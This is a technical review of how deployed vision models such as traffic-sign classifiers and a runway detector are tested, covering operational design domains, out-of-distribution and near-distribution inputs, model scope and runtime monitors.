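# Out-of-distribution and near-distribution inputs in testing deployed vision models: what counts as a realistic operational failure

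## How vision models are tested before and after deployment

A vision model is a computer program that takes an image as input and outputs a statement about it, such as the name of the object in the picture. Engineers train it on many images that people have already labeled with the correct answers, rather than writing its rules by hand. The resulting rules are spread over a very large set of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Carmakers and hospitals use these models where a wrong output can hurt someone, so developers test them before release and, increasingly, monitor them afterwards.

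Testers look for inference errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) defines these as differences between a model's output and the expected result for a given input, under a stated task and stated operating conditions. Testers can use photographs from the place where the model will work, photographs from elsewhere, or artificial images. They can easily find many errors with artificial images, but it is much harder to establish whether those errors predict errors in use.

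### A classifier for European road signs

One example is a traffic-sign classifier that a manufacturer builds into cars sold in Europe. A camera films the road, another program crops the sign from the frame, and the classifier assigns the cropped image to one class from a fixed list, such as speed limit 50, no overtaking or children crossing. The system under test is the trained classifier, which nobody changes while testers look for failures.

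The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires an intelligent speed assistance system (one that shows the driver the current speed limit and either warns of speeding or holds the speed down) to pass a test drive on public roads, normally of 400 kilometres. The system must show the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance, and for at least 80 per cent on each of three types of road. On a 400-kilometre drive, it could show a wrong limit for 40 kilometres and still pass. The requirement excludes faded, bent or snow-covered signs, as well as fog, heavy rain, snowfall and blinding sun. Such exclusions are part of what engineers call the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work.

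The drive tests the whole system, which may use map data as well as the camera, so a correct map entry can hide a misread sign. A separate test partly addresses this problem. The testing body picks at least three speed-limit signs whose positions are missing from the car's map, and the display must show the right number within two seconds of the car passing each one. Three is a small sample, and for all other numerical speed-limit signs the manufacturer submits documents, presumably based on its own tests of the classifier.

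### Training, validation and test sets

Such tests start from a labelled dataset, in which a person has assigned each image a class. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a widely used dataset of road signs, has 51,839 images in 43 classes, according to *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own dataset, TS-1M, covers signs from around the world and has 454 classes.

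Developers divide a dataset into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the numbers inside the model and the validation set to make choices about it, such as its architecture or when to stop training. They leave the test set untouched until the model is final. Test accuracy is the share of test images that the final model classifies correctly. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that a set used to decide when to stop training is still development data, whatever it is called. Trying many models on one test set and keeping the best invalidates the statistical guarantees that come with a fresh test set, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

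Information can also leak from one part of the data to another by accident. A car approaching a sign films it in dozens of nearly identical frames, and if some land in the training set and others in the test set, the test partly measures memory. Zhao and colleagues guard against a version of this by keeping each original image and all its altered copies on the same side of the split. Baygin and colleagues, whose examples are medical, give a general rule based on what will be new in use. Applied to road signs, the rule means that if the classifier will be used on new signs, all images of the test signs must stay out of training, and if it will be used in a new country, all images from that country must. They calculate that 600 recordings from 30 people, 20 each, with a correlation of 0.6 between recordings of the same person, are worth about 48 independent observations. The same calculation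 would apply to 600 frames of 30 signs.

Independence matters because of the theorem that links test accuracy to accuracy in use. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives it in this form: with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ test error + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m ),

where m is the number of test images and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With 10,000 images and δ at 5 per cent, the added margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so a classifier with 1 per cent error on the test set has a true error below 2.4 per cent. With 48 images the margin is about 20 points. The theorem needs no knowledge of how the model works, which is a large part of its appeal.

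The theorem does require every test image to be drawn independently from the same distribution over which the true error is averaged. A carmaker wants to know the error on the road, so its test images would have to be a random sample of what its cars' cameras will film. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) points out that nobody can guarantee this; it is an assumption about how people collected the data. In practice, most developers take the training and test sets from one collection and assume that the images met in use will follow the same distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption. If it holds, test accuracy predicts accuracy in use to within the margin. Otherwise, the theorem still applies to the collection but gives no bound on the error on the road.

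### When the images change

The training distribution is the probability distribution that developers assume their training images came from. They see only samples from it. For example, if a survey car photographs signs in Germany on summer days, a clean 50 km/h sign at the edge of a town is likely under the resulting distribution, a snow-dusted one is almost impossible, and a sign in Greek lettering has zero probability. An input that does not come from the training distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD), whether or not the model handles it correctly.

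Under covariate shift, the images look different but the correct label for any given image stays the same. In symbols, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not, where x is the image and y the label. The standard example, which Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) also use in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, is a model trained on daytime images and then run at night. A 50 speed-limit sign now appears as a glaring disc on a black background, but its correct label is still 50. The causes they list include cameras that have started to blur, more rain or fog than the designers expected, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain.

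Even a slight covariate shift can reduce a model's accuracy. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, took photographs of 14 signs on Austrian motorways and digitally swapped the pictograms, using the Austrian and the German drawings for 24 classes of sign. They applied the same blur, noise and rain to both versions, so the two sets of images differed only in the drawings. A network trained on the German drawings classified 98.85 per cent of its own test images correctly, but only 82.03 per cent of the Austrian ones. A few classes accounted for much of the loss, and accuracy on the worst, a sign concerning lorries with trailers, fell to 1.13 per cent. The images were synthetic and deliberately hard, four of the classes have no German sign and needed a makeshift one, and production models usually train on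 signs from several countries, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much accuracy a real car would lose. But a driver who knows only one country's signs would understand the other's at once, and testing the network only on German drawings would not have revealed the problem.

Semantic shift is a change in what the images show. Yang and colleagues give the example of users uploading selfies to a food classifier. The sign classifier would face semantic shift if a city put up a new sign banning electric scooters. The training set contained no such class, so the correct answer would be missing from the classifier's possible outputs. Existing signs can also be unlisted. Many countries have no complete public catalogue, according to *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019), and the number of sign types outside any known list may run into the thousands.

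Formal definitions of semantic shift differ. Yang and colleagues define it as a change in the distribution of labels, which also changes the distribution of images. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define it as a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same. Read strictly, that formula excludes the scooter sign, because a drawing that has never appeared before also changes p(x), yet their own experiments use such unseen classes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) avoids this problem by defining semantic shift as the appearance of classes not seen during training. Wang and colleagues' suggestion to treat the two shifts as separate axes is more useful than their formula, because one photograph can move along both, as a photograph of a scooter sign at night does.

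Shifts can also begin years after a car has passed its tests. The European Commission requires manufacturers to keep speed-limit reading reliable for at least 14 years after they build the vehicle, and countries redesign their signs in that time. Maletzky and colleagues also tested this case. A network trained on the current Austrian drawings reached 80.18 per cent on a proposed new set, against 98.89 per cent on the current one. Hodge and colleagues therefore describe testing as something that continues through the life of a system. Independent testers check the model before deployment. Afterwards a monitor runs beside it and flags inputs that seem unlike the training data, and the developers have a planned response, which may be a fallback, more data or an updated model. Nobody supplies correct labels on the road, so a car cannot compute its own accuracy, and the monitor has to rely on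 the images and the model's outputs.

### An output for every image

Ordinary software often checks its input. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, mention a square-root function, which should raise an error when given a negative number. An image classifier by itself has no such check. It accepts any array of pixel values of the right shape, so an animal classifier given a picture of a car returns the name of an animal.

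The network labels every image as a road sign, even a pizza, a grey rectangle or random static, because of the last step in its computation. It produces one score per class, and a function called softmax rescales the scores so that they add up to one. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, which with 43 classes is always at least 1/43. A developer can add a rule that rejects predictions with low scores, but Yang and colleagues note that models can assign images of unknown classes to known ones with high confidence, and such a rule would let those through.

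A tester therefore cannot tell from an output alone whether it is wrong. The correct answer has to come from another source, which software testers call an oracle. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines the oracle problem as the situation where checking the result of a test case is extremely difficult or impossible. For a photograph in the test set, the oracle is the person who labelled it, and Guo and colleagues count this labelling among the main burdens of testing these models. If the image is artificial, there is no real sign that anyone could go and look at.

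Testers have partial remedies. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes pseudo-oracles, an idea from the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker in 1982. Testers run several programs built to the same specification on the same input and treat disagreement as a hint of error. The hint is weaker for learned models, because classifiers trained on the same images may well share their mistakes. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) lists metamorphic relations among the common remedies. These are rules about how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way. For example, a classifier should still recognize a 50 speed-limit sign when the image is slightly dimmed.

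Most test input generators, programs that make artificial inputs meant to expose wrong predictions, start from an image with a known label, alter it slightly and assume that the label still applies. Sometimes it doesn't. If a generator gradually closes the left side of the 3 on a 30 speed limit sign, at some point 80 is no longer a wrong output, but the tester's records still label the image as 30. Mirroring can also change the correct label, for example by turning "keep left" into "keep right". Zhao and colleagues had to restrict such changes class by class when they enlarged their dataset.

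### Programs that make images

Small changes to pixels produce only images close to the original, so testers have turned to generative models, which learn from a collection of images to produce new ones that resemble it. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds. In all three, the tester works in a latent space, a compact set of coordinates from which the model produces images. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, while a point in the latent space can be described by far fewer. A small random step in the latent space can change the style, pose or colour of the whole object, whereas a step of similar size among the raw pixels would mostly add speckle.

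A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together. The encoder maps an image to a small cloud of positions in latent space, described by a mean and a spread, and the decoder turns a point drawn at random from that cloud back into an image. Training minimises the sum of two quantities: the difference between the original image and its reconstruction, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the clouds depart from a standard bell curve. The divergence term and the random sampling keep the space smooth, so points near the position of a 50 speed-limit sign tend to decode into something like that sign. A tester can encode a real photograph with a known label, shift its coordinates slightly and decode the result.

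A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two networks, but they train against each other. The generator turns random latent vectors into images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. As one network improves, the other has to improve too. GAN images are often more realistic than those of a VAE, but training is less stable and can end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a narrow range of images. With a GAN, the tester usually has no real photograph to start from. In a conditional GAN, the generator also receives the desired class, which then serves as the expected label.

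During training, a diffusion model learns to reverse a procedure that adds random noise to an image step by step until almost nothing else remains. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, the model that Maryam and colleagues adapted for testing, does this in a latent space, guided by a text prompt, and decodes the final vector into a high-resolution image. A tester can write "a speed limit 50 sign at dusk" and then vary the initial noise to produce different images. The prompt supplies the expected label, but the image is not guaranteed to match it.

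If one of these generated pictures shows a slightly tilted 50 sign at dusk, and everyone who looks at it reads 50 but the classifier outputs 80, the tester has found one image that the classifier gets wrong. This doesn't establish whether a car would make the same error on the road. Thousands of drivers may pass a sign like it every evening, or no driver ever will. The error may even depend on some trace of the image generator that no photograph would contain.

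## Operating conditions, training data and what the model gets right

A test image is inside the operational design domain (ODD) if it shows conditions in which the manufacturer meant the system to work, inside the training distribution if it comes from the same source as the training images, and inside the model scope if the model's output for it is right. Being inside one of these sets doesn't guarantee being inside another. For example, a classifier can misread a clean sign of a familiar type in good light, and it can correctly read a foreign sign that it was not trained on.

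### The operational design domain

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from automated driving. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, reproduces the definition and adds that the conditions can include environment, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Another vocabulary entry, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a system meant only for low-speed traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction work. By contrast, a level 5 vehicle (one that drives itself everywhere) has an unlimited ODD, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*,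 a summary of an international standard on the subject.

The manufacturer chooses the ODD. Under guidance from the University of York, it should provide evidence that the vehicle drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control back to the driver. A manufacturer that cannot show that its vehicle is safe enough may have to narrow the ODD, for instance by no longer claiming that its car reads signs at night. The classifier would still make the same errors, but those at night would fall outside the ODD.

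The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024), defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which developers designed "a given AI/ML constituent" to function as intended, again with environment, geography and time of day as examples. The wording is close to SAE's, but EASA's definition applies only to the machine-learned part, while SAE's applies to a whole driving system or feature. EASA uses a separate term, Operational Domain, for the conditions of the overall system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticizes the lack of further guidance for developers on how to define either one.

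A road-sign classifier has a different operational design domain (ODD) from the car that uses it. A speed assistance system may have to show the right limit when a lorry hides the sign, because it can fall back on its map, but nobody expects the classifier to read a hidden sign. The classifier's ODD may also need conditions that mean little for the whole car, such as a minimum size in pixels for the cropped image. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's ODD through the data that reach the model.

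An ODD written as a list of conditions has to be turned into a set of images before anyone can compare it with training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the set of all images that comply with the stated conditions. Some conditions, such as fog, are visible in the image, but others have to be checked using another source. For example, a cropped picture of a 50 sign doesn't show which country the car is in, but satellite positioning can. This kind of ODD only sorts inputs into permitted and excluded, and giving each condition a probability is a further step.

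### The training distribution

The limits of the training distribution are much harder to define. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, point out that only the training images are unambiguously inside it. They cite a result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that, for data with as many dimensions as images have, new samples almost never lie within the smallest convex region containing the training set. By that standard, even ordinary test images would be outside the distribution. Researchers usually avoid the problem by treating the test set as in-distribution and some other collection as out-of-distribution.

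Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. As they brightened the test images in steps, a trained network's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent on the originals to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. No step marks the point where the images leave the distribution. Measures of distance from the training data give a number for each image, but someone still has to choose the cut-off.

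An unusual image isn't necessarily OOD. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish outliers, which may come from a sparse part of the training distribution, from inputs drawn from a different distribution. If the survey car photographed a few signs dusted with snow, another such photograph from the same survey is rare but in-distribution.

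Researchers also disagree about which changes make an input OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for programs that detect OOD inputs, treats a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution as long as "dog" is one of the model's classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) defends this convention by arguing that a model should generalize beyond its training distribution, so a benchmark should not reward a detector for rejecting blurry dogs. The convention is sensible for scoring detectors but less helpful in testing, because it provides no term for images, such as blurry ones, that differ from those the developers trained on. Farquhar and Gal warn in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* that the ambiguity may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when their result holds only in limited cases. On a wider definition that includes covariate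 shift, the blurry dog is OOD, even though the model may well classify it correctly.

### The model scope

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a classifier f as

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

where x is an image and Ω(x) is the correct answer for it. An input outside this set is out of model scope. For tasks where an answer can be nearly right, such as drawing a box around an object, "correct" becomes "acceptably accurate", and someone has to set the tolerance.

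The scope is specific to one trained model. If the developers retrain the sign classifier on the same images with a different random start, the training distribution and the ODD stay the same, but the scope will probably change. Nobody can map the scope in full, because that would require the correct answer for every possible image. Testers can only check whether individual labelled images fall inside it.

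### Three signs in the York diagram

Hodge and colleagues at the University of York combine these ideas in a diagram. The region W contains everything the system could encounter. C, the ODD, is inside W. M is the model's approximation of the ODD, which covers much of C but leaves a margin uncovered. Small holes in M, labelled B, represent inputs that the model gets wrong because of its structure or training.

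Their examples are road signs. A Chinese sign lies outside C for a car built for the European market. A rare European sign belongs to C, but the training set has so few images of it that the model may not learn it, so it falls in the margin outside M. The holes labelled B represent signs left unlearned because of the developers' choice of training settings. The developers picked the settings that gave the highest overall score, but the resulting model happens to fail on one particular sign, which can be a common one with plenty of training images.

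The diagram is useful because it sorts failures by cause, and different causes need different fixes. More photographs may fix the failure on the rare sign but may not help with the common one, where the developers have to change the training. For the Chinese sign, the car mainly needs to detect that it is outside Europe.

However, M stands partly for what the data cover and partly for what the model has learned, so Hodge and colleagues describe both the margin and the holes as OOD with respect to M. This is an odd use of the term for the common sign. A new photograph of that sign comes from the same distribution as thousands of training photographs, so it is in-distribution, but it is out of model scope because the model still gets it wrong. Even the rare sign appears in the training set a few times, so only the Chinese sign is plainly OOD.

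### Eight combinations

Dario and colleagues avoid this by drawing the training distribution and the model scope as separate regions. They name three kinds of "data threat", or inputs that could make the model fail. ODD violations lie outside the ODD. OOD threats lie inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. In-distribution errors are inputs from the training distribution that the model gets wrong. The Chinese sign is an ODD violation, and the unlearned common sign is an in-distribution error. The rare sign would be an OOD threat if the training set had no images of it. Only in-distribution errors are failures by definition, since the model may handle an ODD violation or an OOD threat correctly.

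Their drawing also puts the whole training distribution inside the ODD, because developers are supposed to collect data to match the stated conditions. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification and that in theory the two are unrelated. If all three boundaries can cross, there are eight combinations of inside and outside. In the examples below, the manufacturer intends the classifier for legible signs on public roads anywhere in the European Union, by day and by night. The training photographs come from German roads in daylight and include some badly faded signs, which the ODD excludes.

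| ODD | Training distribution | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | In | Right | A clean German 50 sign at noon, read as 50 |
| Inside | In | Wrong | A similar sign from a slightly different angle, read as 80 |
| Inside | Out | Right | A German 50 sign lit by headlights at night, read as 50 |
| Inside | Out | Wrong | An Austrian sign about lorries with trailers, read as another sign |
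| Outside | In | Right | A badly faded German 50 sign, read as 50 |
| Outside | In | Wrong | A badly faded German 30 sign, read as 80 |
| Outside | Out | Right | A Chinese 60 sign, which looks much like the European one, read as 60 |
| Outside | Out | Wrong | A Chinese sign with written characters, read as "no overtaking" |

The drawing by Dario and colleagues has no place for the two rows with faded signs, but these cases are plausible. Many of them occurred in the accompanying experiment.

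### A runway detector with three monitors

The model in that experiment is a small version of YOLOv5, an object detector, which draws a box around the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The pictures come from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches, and Dario and colleagues used synthetic ones generated with Google Earth Studio. Their ODD requires, among other things, clear daylight, a fully visible runway and an aircraft inside a "landing cone". The cone covers distances from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, descent angles from 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and up to 4 degrees of deviation to either side, with limits on how far the aircraft may tilt or turn. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (about 64 per cent) were inside the cone. They removed the rest, then trained the model on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five others.

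The test set had 2,212 images of 79 further runways. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box. A drawn box counted as a match only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70 per cent of the area the two boxes covered together. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images.

Dario and colleagues then added three monitors, which reject inputs or outputs that look unsafe:

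- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with the cone and ignores the image.
- The OOD monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges, and rejects images with values that were extreme among the training images.
- The model-scope monitor reads numbers from the detector's last layer and rejects an image if they fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections in training.

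The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all test images. The last column is the number of wrong images accepted divided by the number of all images accepted.

| Monitor | Wrong, rejected | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 15.0 | 16.1 | 19.9 |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 6.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |
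| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 10.5 | 17.7 |

Together, the three monitors cut the share of images that the detector gets wrong but the monitors accept from 20.2 to 10.5 per cent of all images. Dario and colleagues emphasize that the monitors complement each other, since the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. But the reduction comes largely from accepting fewer images. The monitors reject about 41 per cent of all images, and the detector had handled three quarters of those rejected correctly. The error rate among accepted images falls only to 17.7 per cent. Dario and colleagues conclude that the system is available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

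The boundaries were also only weakly connected in this test. The detector was wrong on about 22 per cent of the images outside the landing cone and about 20 per cent of those inside it. It was wrong on about 21 per cent of the images that the OOD monitor flagged and 20 per cent of the others. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught almost as many errors. Only the model-scope monitor did clearly better than chance, and the detector was wrong on about 38 per cent of the images it rejected. The test covered one small detector, the images just outside the cone may differ little from those just inside, and four summary properties are a crude test for OOD inputs. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that the model gets an input wrong because it is outside the ODD or the training distribution.

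A second experiment gave the OOD monitor an easier task. Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The detector got worse in every case. With the heaviest noise, it was wrong on 82 per cent of the images, and the monitor rejected all of them. With the heaviest fog, the detector was still right on about 71 per cent of the images, but the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. The monitor also missed some harmful changes. With medium "frosted" blur, the detector failed on 38.6 per cent of the images, but only 6 per cent of the images were failures that the monitor rejected.

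### Do failures come from out-of-distribution inputs?

A common argument for searching for OOD inputs is that models do well on inputs from their training distribution and badly on others, so failures in use come from OOD inputs. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) opens with the same premises, that models are remarkably accurate on in-distribution test data but often fail unpredictably when inputs deviate from it. Much of the evidence against this argument comes from work on monitors, but it also applies to testing, because testers who search for OOD inputs to find failures rely on the same link between OOD inputs and failures.

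The first premise is true only on average. One network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images on which its developers had trained it. Errors are much more common on new images from the same collections. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) reports test accuracies of 92 to 93 per cent on CIFAR-10 for two standard networks, but 73 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Sceptics could reply that the misclassified images were perhaps slightly OOD, since nobody knows the true distribution behind such collections.

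Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, built the training distribution themselves. They rendered about half a million images of three-dimensional objects in 11 categories, drawing camera and lighting settings at random from fixed ranges. Any other image rendered with settings in those ranges is therefore in-distribution by construction. Starting from an image that the model classified correctly, a search program made small changes to the camera or lights within those ranges until the model made an error or the search ended without finding one.

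Searches over camera settings produced an error in 71 per cent of cases for ResNet18, a standard image network, with an average change of 1.83 per cent of the allowed range. Searches over lighting did so in 42 per cent. For a vision transformer, a newer type of network, camera searches produced errors in 85 per cent of cases and lighting searches in 65 per cent. Networks designed to tolerate shifts of the object within the frame did better but still failed in about half the camera searches. Madan and colleagues found no clear pattern when they plotted the camera settings of misclassified images, so a manufacturer could not exclude the errors by ruling out particular views, such as upside-down ones.

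These percentages are success rates for a search, not error rates in use. The models were also weak, with 75 per cent accuracy for ResNet18 and 58 per cent for the transformer, so nearby errors are less surprising. A simpler experiment in the same paper partly addresses this weakness by attacking only networks with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Madan and colleagues trained these networks to separate points from two boxes that do not overlap, in 20, 100 or 500 dimensions. Until the training sets became very large, the search found an in-distribution error near almost every correctly classified point. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the number of training points needed for robustness almost a hundredfold, and at 500 dimensions 10 million points were not enough.

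Madan and colleagues explain this by geometry. In many dimensions, most points lie close to a boundary between classes, so a model that places the boundary slightly wrong misclassifies inputs close to most of those it gets right. Random test samples rarely hit those errors, so test accuracy can still be nearly perfect. The rendered objects had plain surfaces and a constant background, so it is less certain how far the finding extends to photographs. Madan and colleagues also found errors when they generated new viewpoints of ordinary photographs, but they concede that they cannot be sure those images were in-distribution.

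The second premise, that models do badly on OOD inputs, always holds under semantic shift, where the correct class is not on the model's list. Under covariate shift, it holds to varying degrees, as the fog images show. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) examined seven OOD detectors and found that none could reject most images of new classes without also rejecting many altered images of known classes that the model had classified correctly.

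Even if both premises were generally true, it would not follow that most failures come from OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues tested this step by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew where each image came from. They paired each of three in-distribution datasets with nine OOD sets, covering new classes, covariate shifts and adversarial attacks (small changes designed to fool a model), and used two networks, for 54 scenarios. With new classes, where the detector should do best, the median share of a network's errors that it rejected was below 93 per cent. The median was lower still for covariate shifts and attacks.

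That 93 per cent probably overstates the detector's usefulness, because it depends on how many OOD images the experimenter mixes in. Suppose a classifier with 93 per cent accuracy on familiar images sees 10,000 of them and 10,000 images of new classes. It makes 700 errors on the first group and 10,000 on the second, so the perfect detector catches about 93 per cent of the errors. If only 100 of the images show new classes, the same detector catches 100 errors out of 800, or one in eight. The share of failures that comes from OOD inputs therefore depends partly on how often such inputs occur, and cannot be worked out from the model alone.

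The argument also has a practical weakness, because tools meant to find OOD inputs often measure something else. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. A standard detector based on the network's internal features scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that detectors designed for OOD inputs are also consistently worse at predicting a classifier's errors than the classifier's own highest softmax score.

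Shin and Kim found that unusual inputs do carry some information about failure. They measured how unusual an image's features were for its predicted class, discounted the part that the softmax score already reflects, and combined the result with that score. In 382 of 385 comparisons on altered or unusual images, the combination predicted errors at least as well as the softmax score alone. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best rule for rejecting inputs has to trade off catching misclassified examples against separating in-distribution from out-of-distribution ones, so a single uncertainty score is not enough.

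The argument supports only a fairly modest claim, that strong shifts raise error rates and so OOD inputs are a productive place to look for failures. A tester who looks only there will miss a common road sign that the classifier never learned, and that sign may well cause more wrong readings on the road than any foreign sign.

### Defining OOD by performance

In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications. If no training image contained an eagle, an otherwise ordinary runway image with an eagle in the corner strictly could not have come from the training distribution, yet everyone expects the model to cope with it. Valentin also doubts that a written description of the allowed images would help, because one can always add another condition, and even a precise description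 guarantees little about performance.

Valentin's alternative uses a family of models, which the developers get by retraining with different random seeds, architectures or samples of the training data. An input is in-distribution if it has a true label, if the models' estimates of their own uncertainty are very likely to be reliable for it, and if all the models give similar predictions. Otherwise it is OOD. The eagle picture then counts as in-distribution, while a picture of a cat is OOD because it has no true runway angle.

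Others have proposed simpler versions. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a criterion by Averly and Chao, called model-specific OOD, that depends on whether the model's prediction is correct. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) notes that whether to exclude an image then depends on the model. Guérin and colleagues consider calling a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This definition is unambiguous once the threshold is fixed, but it doesn't determine whether any single image is OOD.

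If an input counts as OOD solely because the model gets it wrong, then "models fail on OOD inputs" is true by definition and explains nothing. Developers could no longer call any error in-distribution, even though the same failures would still occur. They could not report, for example, that a model fails on a sign despite thousands of training images of it, which they need to know before deciding whether to collect more.

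Valentin's definition partly avoids this problem because it depends on agreement among many models, not on one model's error. But agreement is imperfect evidence, since models can agree far from their training data simply because they share a structure, as Valentin's examples show. The requirement of reliable uncertainty estimates is meant to exclude such cases, but testers can check reliability only over groups of images, so the requirement is hard to apply to a single image. The definition can also classify a training image as OOD if the image is ambiguous enough for the retrained models to disagree about it.

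The term "model scope" already covers what these definitions are meant to describe, at least for a single trained model. Agreement among retrained models is also worth measuring, under its own name. "OOD" can then keep its older meaning, which concerns where an image came from. A tester who knows how the developers collected their data can often judge that before running the model.

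## What it means for an image to be near the training data

A near-distribution input is an image that is not in the training set but lies close to the training distribution by some stated measure. Testers want such images because they seem more likely than random static to resemble what a deployed model will receive, but researchers have not agreed on a measure. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues point out in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that papers tend to call an OOD dataset "near" when detectors have trouble telling it from the training data and "far" when they don't, so the label depends as much on the detectors as on the images.

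### Four meanings of "near"

Suppose the training set of a road-sign classifier contains photographs of clean 50 signs in daylight. Researchers might call any of these images near:

- a 50 sign at dusk, which belongs to a known class but looks different
- a 55 sign, if the classifier has no such class
- a picture of a 50 sign from an image generator trained on the same photographs
- a picture that matches the photographs except in one stated respect, such as snow on the ground

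*Repairing Failure-inducing Inputs with Input Reflection* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues) puts changes of appearance in a middle category. Its program, InputReflector, uses a specially trained network to measure the distance from an image to the closest training image. The image counts as in-distribution below one threshold, OOD above a higher one, and "deviating" in between. A deviating image looks different but still shows the same thing, like a blurred photograph of a dress. The network has to learn this ordering because comparing pixels would not produce it. A 55 sign differs from a 50 sign in only one digit, while fog changes almost every pixel without changing the speed limit shown.

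Mukhoti and colleagues call the blurred dress "shifted" and reserve "near" for images that look like the training data but show something else. They measure the two kinds of similarity separately. For looks, they compare the responses of a trained network's layers to two images. For meaning, they train several classifiers on the same data and compute

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

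where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes. The result is high when the classifiers are each confident but choose different classes. A near image then has a small visual distance and a high disagreement. Both measures still depend on networks that somebody trained, so they don't give a definition of nearness that is independent of any model.

Mirzae, Salehi and colleagues (2022), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, also study new classes that resemble known ones. They compared eight detectors that learn one class and must flag everything else. A detector trained on cats might reliably flag a car but miss a tiger. Performance fell by up to 20 per cent when the unfamiliar images came from a similar class. Part of that drop comes from the design, because in one of their main comparisons they chose the class on which detection was worst as the "nearest". But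 they also used datasets of aircraft models, cars and white blood cells, where the classes are similar regardless of how well the detector performs. A detector of this kind in a car might not flag the 55 sign.

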